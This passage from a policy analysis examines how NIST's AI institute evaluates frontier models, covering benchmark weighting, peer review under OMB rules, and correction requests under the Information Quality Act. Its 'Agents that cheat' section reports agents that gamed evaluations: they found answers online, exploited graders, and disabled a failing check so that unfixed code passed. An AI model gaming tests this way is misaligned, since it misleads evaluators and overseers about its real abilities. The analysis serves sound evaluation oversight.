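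The lag also depends on how the subject areas are weighted. CAISI gave each of its five areas equal weight. The results table has three mathematics tests but only one abstract reasoning test, ARC-AGI-2, which may therefore have counted as much as all the mathematics tests together. An evaluator who cared mostly about science could get a much shorter lag from the same scores.

CAISI gave no interval for the eight-month lag, but its figures allow a rough one. If the frontier rose by about 200 points in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, it rose by about 33 points a month, so an error of 28 points in V4 Pro's ability corresponds to a little under a month. The choice of benchmarks moved the estimate by six months. The estimate is therefore a reasonable summary of V4 Pro's performance on CAISI's tests, but a poor basis for saying how far behind DeepSeek is in general. CAISI could check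 the estimate's robustness by leaving out each subject area in turn and reporting how the lag changes.

In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI then dropped ARC-AGI-2 and added ExploitBench, without explaining why or repeating that it had committed to the benchmarks in advance. There may be a good reason, since evaluators have to replace tests as models improve. But committing to benchmarks in advance reassures readers most when the evaluator also explains each change.

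### Agents that cheat

An agent can also score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. In November 2025, CAISI published a study of cheating in its own past evaluations. It built an AI tool to search the records of agents' actions, and people then checked every case of successful cheating the tool reported. CAISI warned that the tool could have missed other cases.

On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions, GPT-5 succeeded three times and OpenAI's o3 once by finding solutions online. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice looked up a newer version of the software in which the bug was already fixed. CAISI caused one leak itself by leaving a Cybench answer in a configuration file that agents could open.

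Others exploited the grading program. In one task on CVE-Bench, which tests whether models can attack known software flaws, GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server by using a particular flaw. It instead flooded the server with random data, and the grader counted the crash as a success. Several models found loopholes in the same few tasks out of the 15. CAISI's version of the test included private tasks, but keeping tasks private does not protect against this kind of cheating. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks with changes that satisfied the tests but did not properly fix the bug, in one case by disabling the failing check.

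CAISI concluded that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, though attempts were much more common. Every model it examined on Cybench tried to guess an answer at least once, but none of the guesses worked.

Even rare cheating can distort the results of a small test. Each CVE-Bench task is worth almost seven percentage points, and three successes on Cybench could raise GPT-5's score by as much as 7.5 points. CAISI used both benchmarks in its September 2025 DeepSeek evaluation, which also included GPT-5 and Opus 4, another model that had bypassed the intended flaw on CVE-Bench. The study does not establish that the same runs produced CAISI's published scores. If they did, cheating would have somewhat exaggerated the American models' lead in hacking.

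CAISI said it would improve its tests, and it deserves credit for publishing evidence against its own results. But neither the V4 Pro report nor the GLM-5.2 report mentions a search for cheating. The hacking challenges in both reports come from a public platform, so solutions may well be online. CAISI could address most of this concern by adding one sentence on internet access and another on how many records it had reviewed.

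### Tasks that a contractor built

When a contractor wrote the tasks, NIST needs to know how the contractor validated them and who else has run them. GPQA-Diamond is a good model for validation. It includes only questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, which is evidence that the questions have clear answers and require expertise. For a hacking task, the equivalent is for a specialist who did not write the task to solve it by the intended route, and for a second specialist to look for ways to get a passing grade without solving it.

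NIST could quantify "known quality" with modest effort by checking a random sample of tasks instead of every task. If it draws 50 at random from a large set and finds no faults, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 6% of the whole set are faulty. If the sample contains faults, NIST could check the remaining tasks before using them.

Use by other evaluators provides a different kind of evidence, because outside users find problems that a benchmark's developers miss. Outside users reported that SWE-bench Verified let agents see future versions of the code, which prompted CAISI to search its own records for the same problem. CVE-Bench's developers also closed several loopholes after releasing it. A private benchmark written for a single customer gets this scrutiny only if the customer arranges it.

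PortBench shows how hard this standard can be to meet, whoever wrote the benchmark. CAISI based its finding that GLM-5.2 is significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 at software engineering on PortBench, but has not reported that anyone else has run the test. It scores each model by the "maximum percentage" of hidden checks that the model's program passed, but doesn't explain whether that means the best of several attempts. In May 2026, CAISI planned to publish a detailed description of PortBench, but its GLM-5.2 report two months later contained only a short one. Until it publishes a fuller description, CAISI could ask its UK counterpart to run the test under a confidentiality agreement and publish both sets of scores.

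## Carrying out peer review before publication

Under OMB's Peer Review Bulletin, specialists who took no part in the work must examine an influential report before the agency releases it. NIST does not apply the bulletin to AI evaluations, because it maintains that none of its information is influential.

### The dispute over OMB's control

The bulletin leaves most choices to the agencies, largely because of a dispute in 2003 and 2004. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Peer Review* (2005), OMB's first draft would have required agencies to tell it in advance which studies might need review and how they planned to review them. OMB argued that agencies' practices were inconsistent. It also saw an apparent conflict of interest when an agency both funds the science behind its own regulations and oversees the review of that science. Critics feared that a central system in OMB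 would be open to political manipulation or control by regulated companies. Some suspected that such proposals were mainly meant to delay regulation.

After receiving nearly 200 comments, OMB gave agencies much more freedom to decide what was influential and how to review it. OMB kept the power to label an assessment highly influential and to approve alternative procedures. Some commenters still wanted more changes, while others thought OMB had badly weakened the bulletin. NIST's blanket statement that it publishes nothing influential gives some support to the second view.

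### The steps

The table shows what OMB requires at each step.

| Step | Any influential report | Extra requirements for a highly influential assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | A public web list of planned reports, updated at least every six months, with a review plan for each | None |
| Method | Letters from individual reviewers, a panel or another suitable form | Public comment on the draft and a public meeting, whenever feasible and appropriate |
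| Reviewers | Experts with a range of scientific views, no part in the work and a check for conflicts of interest | No scientists from the agency itself, with one narrow exception, and no repeat reviewers unless essential |
| Charge (the instructions to reviewers) | Scientific and technical questions only | Publication of the charge in the review report |
| Access | An explanation of the federal quality standards | Enough information to understand the data, analysis and assumptions |
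| Review report | Reviewers' names and employers, with either their full comments or a group view that includes dissents | A short account of each reviewer's credentials and experience |
| Response | Publication of any response the agency writes | A written response that says where the agency agrees, what it will do and why that is enough |

The agenda is hard to apply to AI evaluations, because NIST could not have listed a report on GLM-5.2 before it knew the model was coming. NIST could instead list its reports on Chinese models as a series, since it knows it will keep testing those models. Each review plan states the expected number of reviewers, the expertise they need and whether outsiders may nominate them, and the public may comment on the plan.

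Letter reviews are usually quicker than a panel. OMB recommends them for drafts that cover a single discipline and for sensitive drafts that could do harm if a public panel disclosed them early. It prefers panels when time allows, because reviewers can learn from each other. An AI evaluation often covers several disciplines, which favors a panel, but it may also contain dangerous material, which favors letters.

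OMB advises agencies to write the charge before choosing reviewers, and to combine specific questions with a request for a broad evaluation. For GLM-5.2, a good question would have been whether the test results support the claim that the model is significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 at software engineering. Reviewers should also check that the report identifies its uncertainties and explains how they affect the conclusions. NIST could not ask them whether federal agencies should avoid the model, or how much uncertainty is acceptable, because OMB treats both as policy questions.

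Expertise matters most in choosing reviewers. A report like the one on GLM-5.2 needs reviewers who understand software exploits, biology and the statistics of testing. OMB uses "balance" to mean a range of respected scientific views, not representation for each interested party. NIST might therefore invite one statistician who trusts combined capability scores and another who doubts them, but it would not have to include Z.ai.

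When NIST sends out the draft, it must add a notice that it has not formally disseminated the information and that the draft does not represent its policy. With that notice, the draft does not count as a dissemination.

An agency may hire an outside organization to choose the reviewers, manage the review or both. OMB allows this for any influential report but never requires it. It suggests scientific societies, firms that specialize in peer review and experienced nonprofits. Outside management would be most useful when an agency has an obvious stake in the result, as the Commerce Department did after Secretary Lutnick promoted the DeepSeek findings. The manager has to apply the same conflict-of-interest rules. OMB describes the manager as "independent of the agency", so a firm that sells evaluation tasks to NIST would be a poor choice.

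### Reviewers who hold evaluation contracts

Few people can judge a set of hacking or biology tasks, and some of them already work for NIST under contract. The scope of their contracts determines whether they may review a report.

A contractor's employee who wrote tasks for the report or helped run the tests cannot review it, because OMB bars anyone who took part in developing the work and provides no exception. A colleague at the same firm who had no part in the work still has a conflict of interest, since a favorable review would benefit their employer.

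A reviewer whose contract with the institute covers other work is a harder case. OMB generally sees no problem with scientists who won research grants from the agency through open, peer-reviewed competition, because they chose their own research questions. It is more wary of consultants and contractors but does not exclude them. NIST should first look for someone equally qualified who has no contract. If it finds nobody, it may use the contractor, but OMB says it should consider disclosing the conflict publicly. It must tell the reviewer about any such disclosure when recruiting them. In an AI evaluation, disclosure would reveal almost nothing new, because the main contracts are already public.

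Competition between contractors creates another conflict of interest. OMB uses the National Academy of Sciences' definition, which includes anything that could give a person or organization an unfair competitive advantage. NIST has chemical and biological agreements with five organizations that may compete for its orders. If NIST asked SecureBio to review private tasks that Battelle had written, SecureBio would see a rival's unpublished work. A university biologist with no plans to bid would be a better reviewer.

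Someone with a disqualifying conflict of interest can still give the reviewers information. NIST could ask a contractor how it built its tasks and pass the answers to the reviewers, as long as NIST does not count the contractor as a reviewer.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is an obvious source of reviewers for reports that CAISI writes alone. Its staff are not NIST employees, so they could review even a highly influential assessment. But OMB notes that collaborating on a study reduces independence, and the two institutes often collaborate, so NIST should ideally include at least one reviewer from elsewhere.

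### Exemptions and waivers

NIST could skip or postpone the review of an influential AI report on several grounds. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Ground | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| National security or foreign affairs | Review would interfere with the need for secrecy or promptness | A warning about a foreign model's hacking ability just before its release |
| Health or safety | The agency determines that the finding is time-sensitive | A warning that a new model gives usable instructions for spreading a disease |
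| A licensing decision or similar proceeding | The agency has not determined that review is practical and appropriate and that the finding is novel or likely to set a precedent | A test result issued as part of a decision on one company's export license |
| Deferral by the agency head | A compelling reason, and review as soon as practicable afterward | A report with a legal deadline that NIST cannot move |
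| Waiver by the agency head | A compelling reason | An emergency that no exemption covers |

The national security exemption is the most natural one for CAISI, but a report does not qualify on its subject alone. Secrecy is a weak reason to skip peer review when NIST is about to publish the findings anyway. NIST could protect its private tasks by having reviewers sign confidentiality agreements, and OMB requires reviews to respect confidential business information and intellectual property.

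Promptness is a better reason, but it depends on the timing. It would have been hard to invoke for GLM-5.2, because the model had already been publicly available for a month when NIST published the report. Parts of that report, such as the scores on high school mathematics problems, also have little to do with national security.

OMB's example of a time-sensitive health finding is one based mainly on a recent clinical trial that experts had adequately reviewed before it began, so the agency can publish the finding quickly. OMB does not define "safety", and it would be hard to justify applying the word to everything that people call AI safety. A finding that a model helps people make a pathogen fits the exemption much better than a finding that it writes code well.

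OMB expects waivers to be rare because the exemptions already provide flexibility. An exemption does not automatically cover later uses of the same information. If the Commerce Department released a CAISI finding as part of a licensing decision, and NIST then put it in a general report, NIST would have to consider again whether the finding needs peer review.

An agency may also rely on an adequate earlier review, but this would seldom be enough for a model evaluation. For example, a journal may have reviewed the paper that introduced a benchmark, but its reviewers did not see CAISI's scores.

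### How NIST reviews its own work

Since NIST says it has no influential information, it posts no agenda of planned reviews. It does review its research internally, through the Editorial Review Board. NIST says five people typically read each manuscript by its scientists: the author's group leader, two technical reviewers, the division chief and a member of the board. The board's chair then makes a quick final check. The readers assess whether the data support the conclusions, whether the results are accurate within an acceptable uncertainty, and whether the paper follows NIST policy.

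The board can refuse to approve an author's work. NIST's *Summary Report on Scientific Integrity*, which describes policies from about 2011, states that the board must then give recommendations that would lead to approval if the author accepted them. An author who disagrees can eventually appeal to NIST's director. Some of these details may have changed since 2011. *Evaluating the Impact of Changes to the Internal Publication Review Policy* (Fung, Hall and colleagues, August 2025) presents a survey of NIST staff about recent changes to the review process.

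This is a serious review, but it would need changes to satisfy the bulletin. Two of the five readers are the author's managers, who may have helped plan the work. The two technical reviewers could qualify even if they work for NIST, since OMB bars agency scientists from reviewing an assessment only if it is highly influential. However, NIST would have to publish their names and a report of their findings, and its review system is behind the agency's firewall.

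NIST could ask OMB to approve its internal review as an alternative procedure. OMB has said this would be acceptable for large science agencies with varied research and few regulatory duties, and gives the National Institutes of Health (NIH) as its example. Scientists from one part of such an agency may review another part's work if the agency head confirms in writing that no reviewer had a role in the work or holds a management or policy position. NIST fits the description fairly well, although it is much smaller than NIH. If OMB approved, a statistician from another NIST laboratory could review a CAISI report.

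Contractors' economic impact studies get a weaker check. The contract overseers who review them know the work well, but they may have chosen the contractor, and a harsh review would reflect badly on their management of the contract. NIST's guidelines contain no separate rule for AI tasks written by contractors. If NIST treated these tasks like economic impact studies, nobody outside the project would check them before they affected a published score.

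NIST does not appear to have said publicly how it reviews CAISI's evaluations of particular models. The CAISI report on GLM-5.2 names no reviewers and gives no date of approval by the Editorial Review Board. CAISI's papers in NIST's technical series give more detail about their review. For example, in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) state that the board approved their report on February 13, 2026, and thank three outside reviewers, from UK AISI, the Partnership on AI and the Center for Democracy and Technology, and two from NIST.

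Someone may have reviewed the GLM-5.2 report even though the details are missing. NIST allows many kinds of review for scientific information, including a supervisor's reading of the draft, and does not require the report to mention them. But NIST would have trouble avoiding requests for correction by calling the report a fundamental research communication, because NIST says all such communications go through the board. If this report did not, that is evidence that NIST classifies it as something else.

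### Fitting a review into the GLM-5.2 schedule

CAISI finished its assessment 22 days after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and NIST published the report nine days later. A simple letter review could have fit into those nine days if NIST had prepared for it.

Most of the preparation does not depend on which model is being evaluated. NIST could keep standard instructions for reviewers of this type of evaluation and a pool of perhaps a dozen reviewers who have already disclosed their finances and contracts. While CAISI ran its tests, NIST could choose three reviewers from the pool and check them for ties to Z.ai, its competitors and any firm that had supplied tasks. It could send them the 21-page draft on July 8, ask for comments by July 13 and spend the next three days revising the draft and writing a short response. This schedule would be tight, and a serious objection should delay publication.

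If the report were highly influential, NIST would also have to consider a public meeting and a public comment period, which could not fit into nine days. The bulletin requires them only "whenever feasible and appropriate", and OMB accepts that a rigorous but confidential review may suit a sensitive assessment. NIST could therefore keep to nearly the same schedule, as long as it used no reviewers from its own staff and published a full response.

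Such a review would probably have improved the report. For example, CAISI gives Anthropic's Mythos Preview a score of 95.0 ± 3.5 on a mathematics test with 58 questions. Under the usual formula, an error of 3.5 points corresponds to only about 40 answers, so CAISI may have given the model only part of the test. The other models' errors on that test are between 0.7 and 1.3 points. A statistician would probably have asked why the errors differed.

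The report's cover is also dated July 8, but the text gives Z.ai's market value as of July 17, so someone changed the text after CAISI had completed the assessment. Updating a market value is harmless, but if reviewers have approved a draft, NIST needs to tell them about any later changes to the findings.

### Reconciling speed with review

CAISI's usual pace leaves some time for review. It published its reports 31 days after the release of GLM-5.2 and 36 days after the release of Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out only seven days after that model's release.

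The most promising way to save time is to review the method in advance. Reviewers would examine the choice of benchmarks, the token budgets, the grading and the statistical model once. Later reviewers would check only whether CAISI had followed the method and interpreted the results fairly. OMB recommends having experts examine the input data and the model specification before an agency invests in an analysis. OMB also lets agencies apply an approved alternative procedure to a whole group of reports, so NIST would not need new permission for each model.

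Public comments on AI 800-2, CAISI's draft guidance, have already brought in some outside views on method. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents findings on how reliable AI agents are. Such comments are useful, but OMB does not accept them as peer review, because public comment does not ensure that qualified and impartial specialists have examined the draft.

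Reviewing a method in advance also leaves gaps. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document for AI evaluation, excludes safeguard testing, the interpretation of results and evaluations of agents, though it refers readers to AI 800-2 and other guidance on agents. The excluded topics make up large parts of the GLM-5.2 report. Reviewers could not tell from even a complete method that CAISI had given one model fewer questions than the others. They would also need to review the method again whenever CAISI replaced a benchmark, as it did between its reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

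An agency can also publish first and review afterward, which OMB allows as a deferral. This is reasonable in an emergency but bad as a routine practice. By the time the reviewers report, a company may have dropped the model, and officials who have defended a finding in public will be less willing to change it. Review after release is most useful when the agency plans a second, fuller report that can take account of the criticism.

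NIST's third option is to label the result preliminary, as UK AISI and CAISI did for Kimi K3. Moonshot AI made the model available on July 16, 2026, and planned to release its parameters by July 27. The institutes published on July 23, so people could learn what the model could do before anyone could download it. This is the best case so far for publishing promptly rather than waiting for a full review.

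The institutes supported the label by explaining what was missing. They had run only selected tests because of how the model was hosted. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability came from one benchmark with 41 tasks, so they gave that estimate a wider confidence interval than their estimates for the other models. They also warned that their simulated corporate network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a planted route for the attacker.

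These warnings help the assessment meet the standard of objectivity, but they do not replace peer review. A preliminary finding on NIST's website still counts as a dissemination, because the bulletin's exception for drafts covers only those that an agency distributes for review. Two institutes working together may catch each other's mistakes, but neither can independently review a report it helped write.

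A preliminary label also does not show readers which findings are uncertain. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on the simulated network in one of ten attempts. This shows that it can do so, as the institutes concluded, but its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The finding that it is weaker than the best American models at developing exploits is much more certain. It never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 tasks, whereas those models achieved it in 20 of them on average.

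For most reports, it would be best to review the method in advance and then get two or three written reviews of the draft. NIST could reserve the preliminary label for results it needs to publish within days. Even then, one outside reader could find problems quickly. For example, the Kimi K3 assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, but CAISI's own report, published six days earlier, gives it 21.4%. The institutes may have used different settings or added more attempts, but they do not explain the difference.

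## Asking the agency to correct a finding

An outsider can ask NIST to correct a discrepancy after publication, such as the two different ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2. An email may be enough. If it isn't, anyone affected by the information can file a formal request for correction under the IQA, which NIST has to answer in writing.

### Who can file

NIST accepts correction requests from any "affected person", meaning an individual or entity that uses the information, benefits from it or is harmed by it. A company that chose a model because of a CAISI report qualifies as a user, and a developer whose model scored badly qualifies because of the harm. A developer could probably also object to a rival's inflated score if it explained how the score hurt its own sales.

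Foreign developers can also file requests. NIST's definition of a person includes corporations and has no nationality requirement, so Z.ai or Moonshot AI could file in its own name. It is less certain whether a foreign government could file, because the definition includes public organizations but lists only state and local governments, not national ones.

A contractor could request a correction if, for example, a NIST report misdescribed its tasks or wrongly attributed a fault to them. The contractor would have trouble showing harm if the report did not name it. Its contract might also forbid it to use the disputed data without the contracting officer's permission, which could prevent it from attaching its best evidence. A contractor that hopes for more orders from NIST has good reason to raise the problem privately instead.

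### The request and the first decision

A request goes to the director of NIST's Management and Organization Office. It must contain five things:

1. The requester's name, address, and telephone number or email address.
2. A statement that the request is made under Section 515, the IQA.
3. A precise description of the disputed information, including when and where the requester obtained it.
4. An explanation of how the requester is affected.
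5. A specific statement of how the information breaks the quality guidelines and why the requester believes it is wrong.

The fifth item takes the most work because the requester must show that a number is wrong and explain how the error violates a rule, such as the requirement that outside information be of known quality. The requester bears the burden of proof for both the need for a correction and the type of correction, so a careful request also states what should replace the disputed text.

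If an item is missing from a request, NIST takes no action but tells the requester, who may amend and resubmit it. NIST also refuses to consider a request if the correction would serve no useful purpose. Its example is atomic time, which is useful only for a stated short period. NIST might want to treat the scores of superseded AI models the same way, but CAISI's reports do not state an expiry date. The exclusion also does not apply to recurring errors, such as a fault in a program that CAISI uses repeatedly in its evaluations.

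A complete request goes to the chief of the division that issued the information. The chief decides whether the request "states a claim", meaning its allegations, if true, would show a breach of the guidelines. If it does, the chief investigates and decides whether to make a correction. The requester gets no hearing. NIST aims to send a decision or a status report within 60 days and must respond within 120 days unless the requester agrees to a longer period. The decision must address each data quality argument without giving opinions on policy.

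The division's staff have the records and understand the work, but they are also judging their own report. The appeal is meant to compensate for that. The requester has 30 days to appeal to NIST's associate director for laboratory programs, and nobody involved in the first decision may take part in the second. NIST usually aims to decide appeals within 60 days, but its guidelines set no maximum.

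Appeals at the AI institute may be less independent than they look. In November 2026 the head of NIST was also the institute's acting director, and NIST's guidelines do not say who would act as the institute's division chief. If the acting director made the first decision, the appeal would go to that person's subordinate. NIST could avoid this by having a less senior manager make the first decision.

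OMB sees the drafts of both replies before the requester does. NIST committed to this in 2019, when it adopted parts of M-19-15. OMB checks whether a draft follows the procedural rules, such as answering each argument and giving no opinions on policy. This review may discourage evasive answers, but OMB does not necessarily check the science.

### When NIST can presume that it is right

Information that has been through formal, independent, external peer review is presumed to be objective, and the requester has to rebut the presumption. If the information is influential, the review must also have met the Peer Review Bulletin's requirements.

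An agency benefits from the presumption only if it held such a review. Review by the Editorial Review Board does not count because the board is internal, and NIST does not claim the presumption even for papers that outside journals have reviewed. CAISI names no outside reviewers in its GLM-5.2 report, so NIST would probably have to defend that report without the presumption. The requester would still bear the burden of proof but would not have to explain why independent experts had missed the error.

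Even a good review can miss some errors. Reviewers who read a draft would not notice a wrong setting in software they never ran.

### A disputed score

Suppose CAISI reports that a developer's new open-weight model solved 42% of 200 public coding tasks at its maximum reasoning setting. A contractor wrote the agent software, and a mistake in it left the model at its default reasoning setting.

The developer cannot see the contractor's code, but it can run the public tasks itself. Its model scores 55% at the maximum setting and 43% at the default. The maximum-setting score is 13 points above CAISI's, about 2.6 times the standard error of the difference, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. The default score almost matches CAISI's, which suggests that the contractor ran the model at the default setting. This is strong evidence but not proof, since a different fault could lower the score by a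 similar amount.

The developer could draft its request like this.

| Element | Draft |
|---|---|
| Identity | The company's name and business address, and the email address of the engineer who ran the tests |
| Legal basis | "We submit this request under Section 515 of Public Law 106-554." |
| Disputed information | The 42% score in the report's results table, which the company downloaded from NIST's website on March 2, and the two sentences that rely on it |
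| Effect on the requester | "Two customers cited this score when they chose another model." |
| Breach and error | "The report states that the model ran at maximum reasoning. Our tests indicate that it ran at the default. The score is therefore inaccurate, and the agent software was not of known quality." |
| Correction sought | A new run at the maximum setting, with a corrected score and comparisons, or at least a note that the published score is for the default setting |

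Because the request relies on the report's own statement about the setting, the dispute is about a factual error rather than a disagreement over how to test models. If CAISI had not stated the setting, the developer could argue instead that NIST failed to disclose an important assumption.

Much of the evidence that would settle the matter is out of the developer's reach.

| Evidence | Who has it | Whether the developer can get it |
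|---|---|---|
| Public tasks and the developer's own results | The developer | Yes |
| Server logs of the test | The developer, if CAISI used its service, and otherwise probably only CAISI | Only if CAISI used its service |
| The settings sent to the model and its recorded answers | CAISI, if it saved them | Only if NIST releases them |
| The agent software and its earlier versions | The contractor, and CAISI if the contractor delivered them | Possibly, through a public records request |
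| Private tasks, if the test had used them | CAISI, the contractor or both | Almost certainly not |

A hosting company might not have logs either, because NIST has sought hosts that keep no record of its queries. Public records requests can also be very slow if the agency resists.

The developer should therefore name the record that would settle the question, in this case the settings sent to the model during a single task. The division chief has to investigate "relevant material" once a request states a claim, and checking one setting could take only minutes. Naming the record matters even more when the tasks are private, because the developer could then show only that the setting affects scores on similar public tasks, which would be much weaker evidence.

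### The request on NIST's list

NIST's current page lists correction requests from only one year, 2025, all from a single case. That case also concerned a benchmark number that NIST had taken from someone else. The number appeared in a March 2025 report on post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. NIST compared several candidate systems and reported that one of them, Classic McEliece, needed about 114 million processor cycles to generate one type of key.

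The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, a member of the Classic McEliece team, first used NIST's public mailing list to ask for a correction. NIST replied that its figures matched the benchmarks it had cited. On May 7, Bernstein made a formal request, *Section 515 of Public Law 106-554* (2025), arguing that the number was about four times too high. He thought NIST had used results for an older version of the software, and he cited the rules on known quality and measurement uncertainty.

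NIST denied the request on August 4, 2025, after 89 days. It first argued that the guidelines did not apply because the report belonged to a technical series that NIST treats as fundamental research communications. It also addressed the substance of the request, saying that it had copied the number accurately from Open Quantum Safe, a well-known open-source project, and that the number reflected the latest version of Classic McEliece. NIST added that only one of 48 data points from that source was in dispute and that a better figure would not have changed its conclusions.

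In his appeal five days later, *Appeal under Section 515 of Public Law 106-554* (2025), Bernstein dropped his first explanation and traced the number to an Open Quantum Safe data file, where it matched a result of 114,188,667 cycles. The project had measured its own adaptation of Classic McEliece, which used a much slower sorting routine. When Bernstein ran the adaptation, key generation took about 126 million cycles, which fell to about 40 million when the original sorting routine was restored. The submitted software took about 31 million on the same computer.

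That is convincing evidence that NIST mislabeled the number, especially since Bernstein published the commands for repeating the test. He also found a copying error in NIST's entry for another candidate, BIKE. NIST had put 1,428, a speed in operations per second, in a column for thousands of cycles. The source gave about 1,751 thousand cycles.

NIST rejected the appeal on January 22, 2026, after 166 days. It said an entirely new group had reviewed the case, and it blamed the delay on a 43-day lapse in government funding. Even excluding those 43 days, the appeal took about twice NIST's 60-day target. NIST stood by the data and repeated that the report was outside the guidelines. It also said replacing one number with a figure from a different source would be inappropriate.

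Using one source for all the candidates is a reasonable way to keep a comparison consistent, but it doesn't justify describing one program's results as another's. Copying a number correctly also doesn't show that it measures what the report says it measures. NIST had a better argument about the number's importance. In the mailing list discussion *Classic McEliece* (2025), another participant, John Mattsson, agreed that the figures were probably wrong but doubted that key generation speed mattered much for the system's main use. But a number that is too unimportant to change a decision can still need correcting.

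The case is a bad precedent for anyone who disputes an AI evaluation. NIST classified the report as fundamental research even though it used the report to announce which system it would standardize, which looks like an official position. Bernstein objected that NIST could exempt any publication by putting it in the right series. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 has no series number or recorded approval by the Editorial Review Board, so NIST would need a different argument to exempt it. If future evaluations appeared in NIST's technical series, NIST could repeat the argument it made to Bernstein.

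Informal requests sometimes work better. According to Bernstein, NIST promptly corrected another number in the same set of tables, from 4,246 to 446, after someone pointed out the error. A developer who finds an obvious error should probably email the agency first and use the formal procedure only if it refuses to make the correction.

### The World Trade Center requests

NIST's list does not include requests it received years earlier about its investigation of the World Trade Center collapses on September 11, 2001, which drew on contracted work. In 2007, a group that included relatives of victims asked NIST to correct its findings on the twin towers. In 2020, Architects & Engineers for 9/11 Truth and some relatives challenged its findings on a third building, 7 World Trade Center. Both groups argued that explosives had brought the buildings down. NIST had attributed all three collapses to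 fire, combined in the towers with damage from the aircraft, and it refused both requests.

The people who made these requests wanted NIST to abandon the main conclusions of long investigations, so its refusals are weak evidence of how it would treat a mistaken setting. The requests show that the procedure is open both to people who reject a finding altogether and to those who have found a specific error. NIST has to answer both, although it may reject requests that are frivolous or repetitive.

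No request about an AI evaluation appears on NIST's list, and none is publicly known at any other agency.

### How often requests succeed

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Information Quality Act* (2015) examined 30 agencies and found 87 requests for correction from fiscal years 2010 through 2014. The agencies did not make the requested correction in 59 cases, so at most 28 requests, or about a third, could have fully succeeded. In 15 of the 59, the agency had dealt with the matter through another procedure.

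The Interior Department, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Health and Human Services together received 61 of the 87 requests. The Commerce Department received eight. Its officials told GAO that most of its research, apart from climate research, was relatively noncontroversial. That may not be true of reports that rank American and Chinese AI models.

By GAO's count, agencies reported more than 24,000 correction requests in fiscal 2003 but only 62 the next year. The drop came from a change in classification. According to OMB's *Information Quality Act Reporting Code and Analysis Repository*, 24,433 of the early requests were revisions to flood insurance maps. In a 2005 report to Congress that Copeland summarizes, OMB counted 85 substantive requests across the two years. Agencies initially denied 45 of these. Requesters appealed 28 of the denials, and agencies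 had rejected 13 of the appeals by the end of fiscal 2004.

OMB's data now run through fiscal 2023, which ended before CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek. The last five years of data are less reliable because OMB collected them all at once and did not fully audit them. Some agencies have had nothing to report. NRC's *Information Quality*, a page kept by the nuclear power regulator, lists no requests for any year from 2003 to 2022.

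An agency can refuse a correction request without ruling on the evidence, as the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) did in March 2014. An advocacy group, Cause of Action, wanted the commission to disclose the statistics behind its claim that a product was very hazardous. The commission refused because the dispute was already part of an adjudicative proceeding. Cause of Action appealed in April and withdrew the appeal in May. CPSC lists the request under corrections to technical reports, although the dates match a case that GAO describes as a challenge to a recall announcement.

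NIST has a similar exclusion for information limited to adjudicative processes. The exclusion could apply to a test result that appeared only in an enforcement case against a particular developer, but not to one that NIST had also published in a general report.

Some requests for correction succeed. The US Fish and Wildlife Service agreed to correct flawed information about the Florida panther after an appeal by an agency whistleblower and the advocacy group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, according to the Center for Effective Government. The whistleblower's involvement probably helped, because outsiders seldom know how an agency produced its figures. A contractor's employee might have similar knowledge of an AI evaluation.

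### A tool for delay, or too weak?

GAO counted 87 requests, or about 17 a year across 30 agencies. Critics who feared that the IQA would delay regulation, such as OMB Watch and Public Citizen, had predicted a flood of challenges. Private citizens and advocacy organizations use the procedure as well as industry. Private citizens filed 16 of the requests and individual businesses filed 13. Trade associations and advocacy organizations filed another 50, but GAO combined the two groups, so its total does not show how many requests came from industry.

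Correction requests could do harm even if few are filed, because one request could delay an important regulation, or the prospect of a dispute could discourage an agency from publishing at all. Delay is a smaller danger for CAISI's reports than for regulations, because a requester can challenge a report only after NIST has released it, and NIST's guidelines do not require the agency to take the report down while it considers the request.

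The more realistic danger is that correction requests could delay the institute's next report. A point-by-point reply takes time from the people who run the tests, and an appeal requires a second group of reviewers. A large AI company could afford to challenge every unfavorable score, while the institute is small. NIST can reject duplicate requests, but not a series of different, plausible ones.

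The opposite complaint, that the process is too weak, has more evidence behind it and comes partly from the side that was supposed to benefit. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Petition for Rulemaking on Enforcement of the Information Quality Act* (2020) alleges that two agencies failed to comply with M-19-15 when handling the group's requests. It quotes OMB's finding that agencies often extended their deadlines and took a year or more to give a substantive response. GAO describes one request, about an advertisement on childhood lead poisoning, that the EPA and the housing department took more than 18 months to refuse.

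M-19-15's 120-day limit should prevent the longest delays in first decisions, but even a faster process is slow for AI. Bernstein's case took 260 days from the formal request to the final decision. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 about eight months after Kimi K2 Thinking, so a similar dispute over the older model's score could have lasted until its replacement was out, when few customers would care about the correction.

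Requesters also have little power to force a correction. The issuing office makes the first decision, the agency also handles the appeal, and federal courts have generally declined to review denials. A former head of the OMB office that oversees the IQA told GAO that the law lost most of its momentum after those rulings.

The procedure is still worth using for a specific, checkable error, because NIST must give reasons that others can examine. In its first reply to Bernstein, NIST insisted that the number did not come from the older software. The reply did not persuade him that the number was right, but it led him to recheck the source, where he found the slower sorting routine.

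## Whether a court will order a correction

A developer can sue if NIST rejects its appeal, but no court appears to have ordered an agency to correct information under the IQA. A suit has to overcome three obstacles:

1. The developer needs a legal right to have the information corrected.
2. It needs standing, meaning a concrete injury that the agency caused and that a court order would probably repair.
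3. It usually has to challenge a "final agency action". The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how federal agencies operate, lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions only once they are final. An action is final if the agency has finished deciding and the result has legal consequences.

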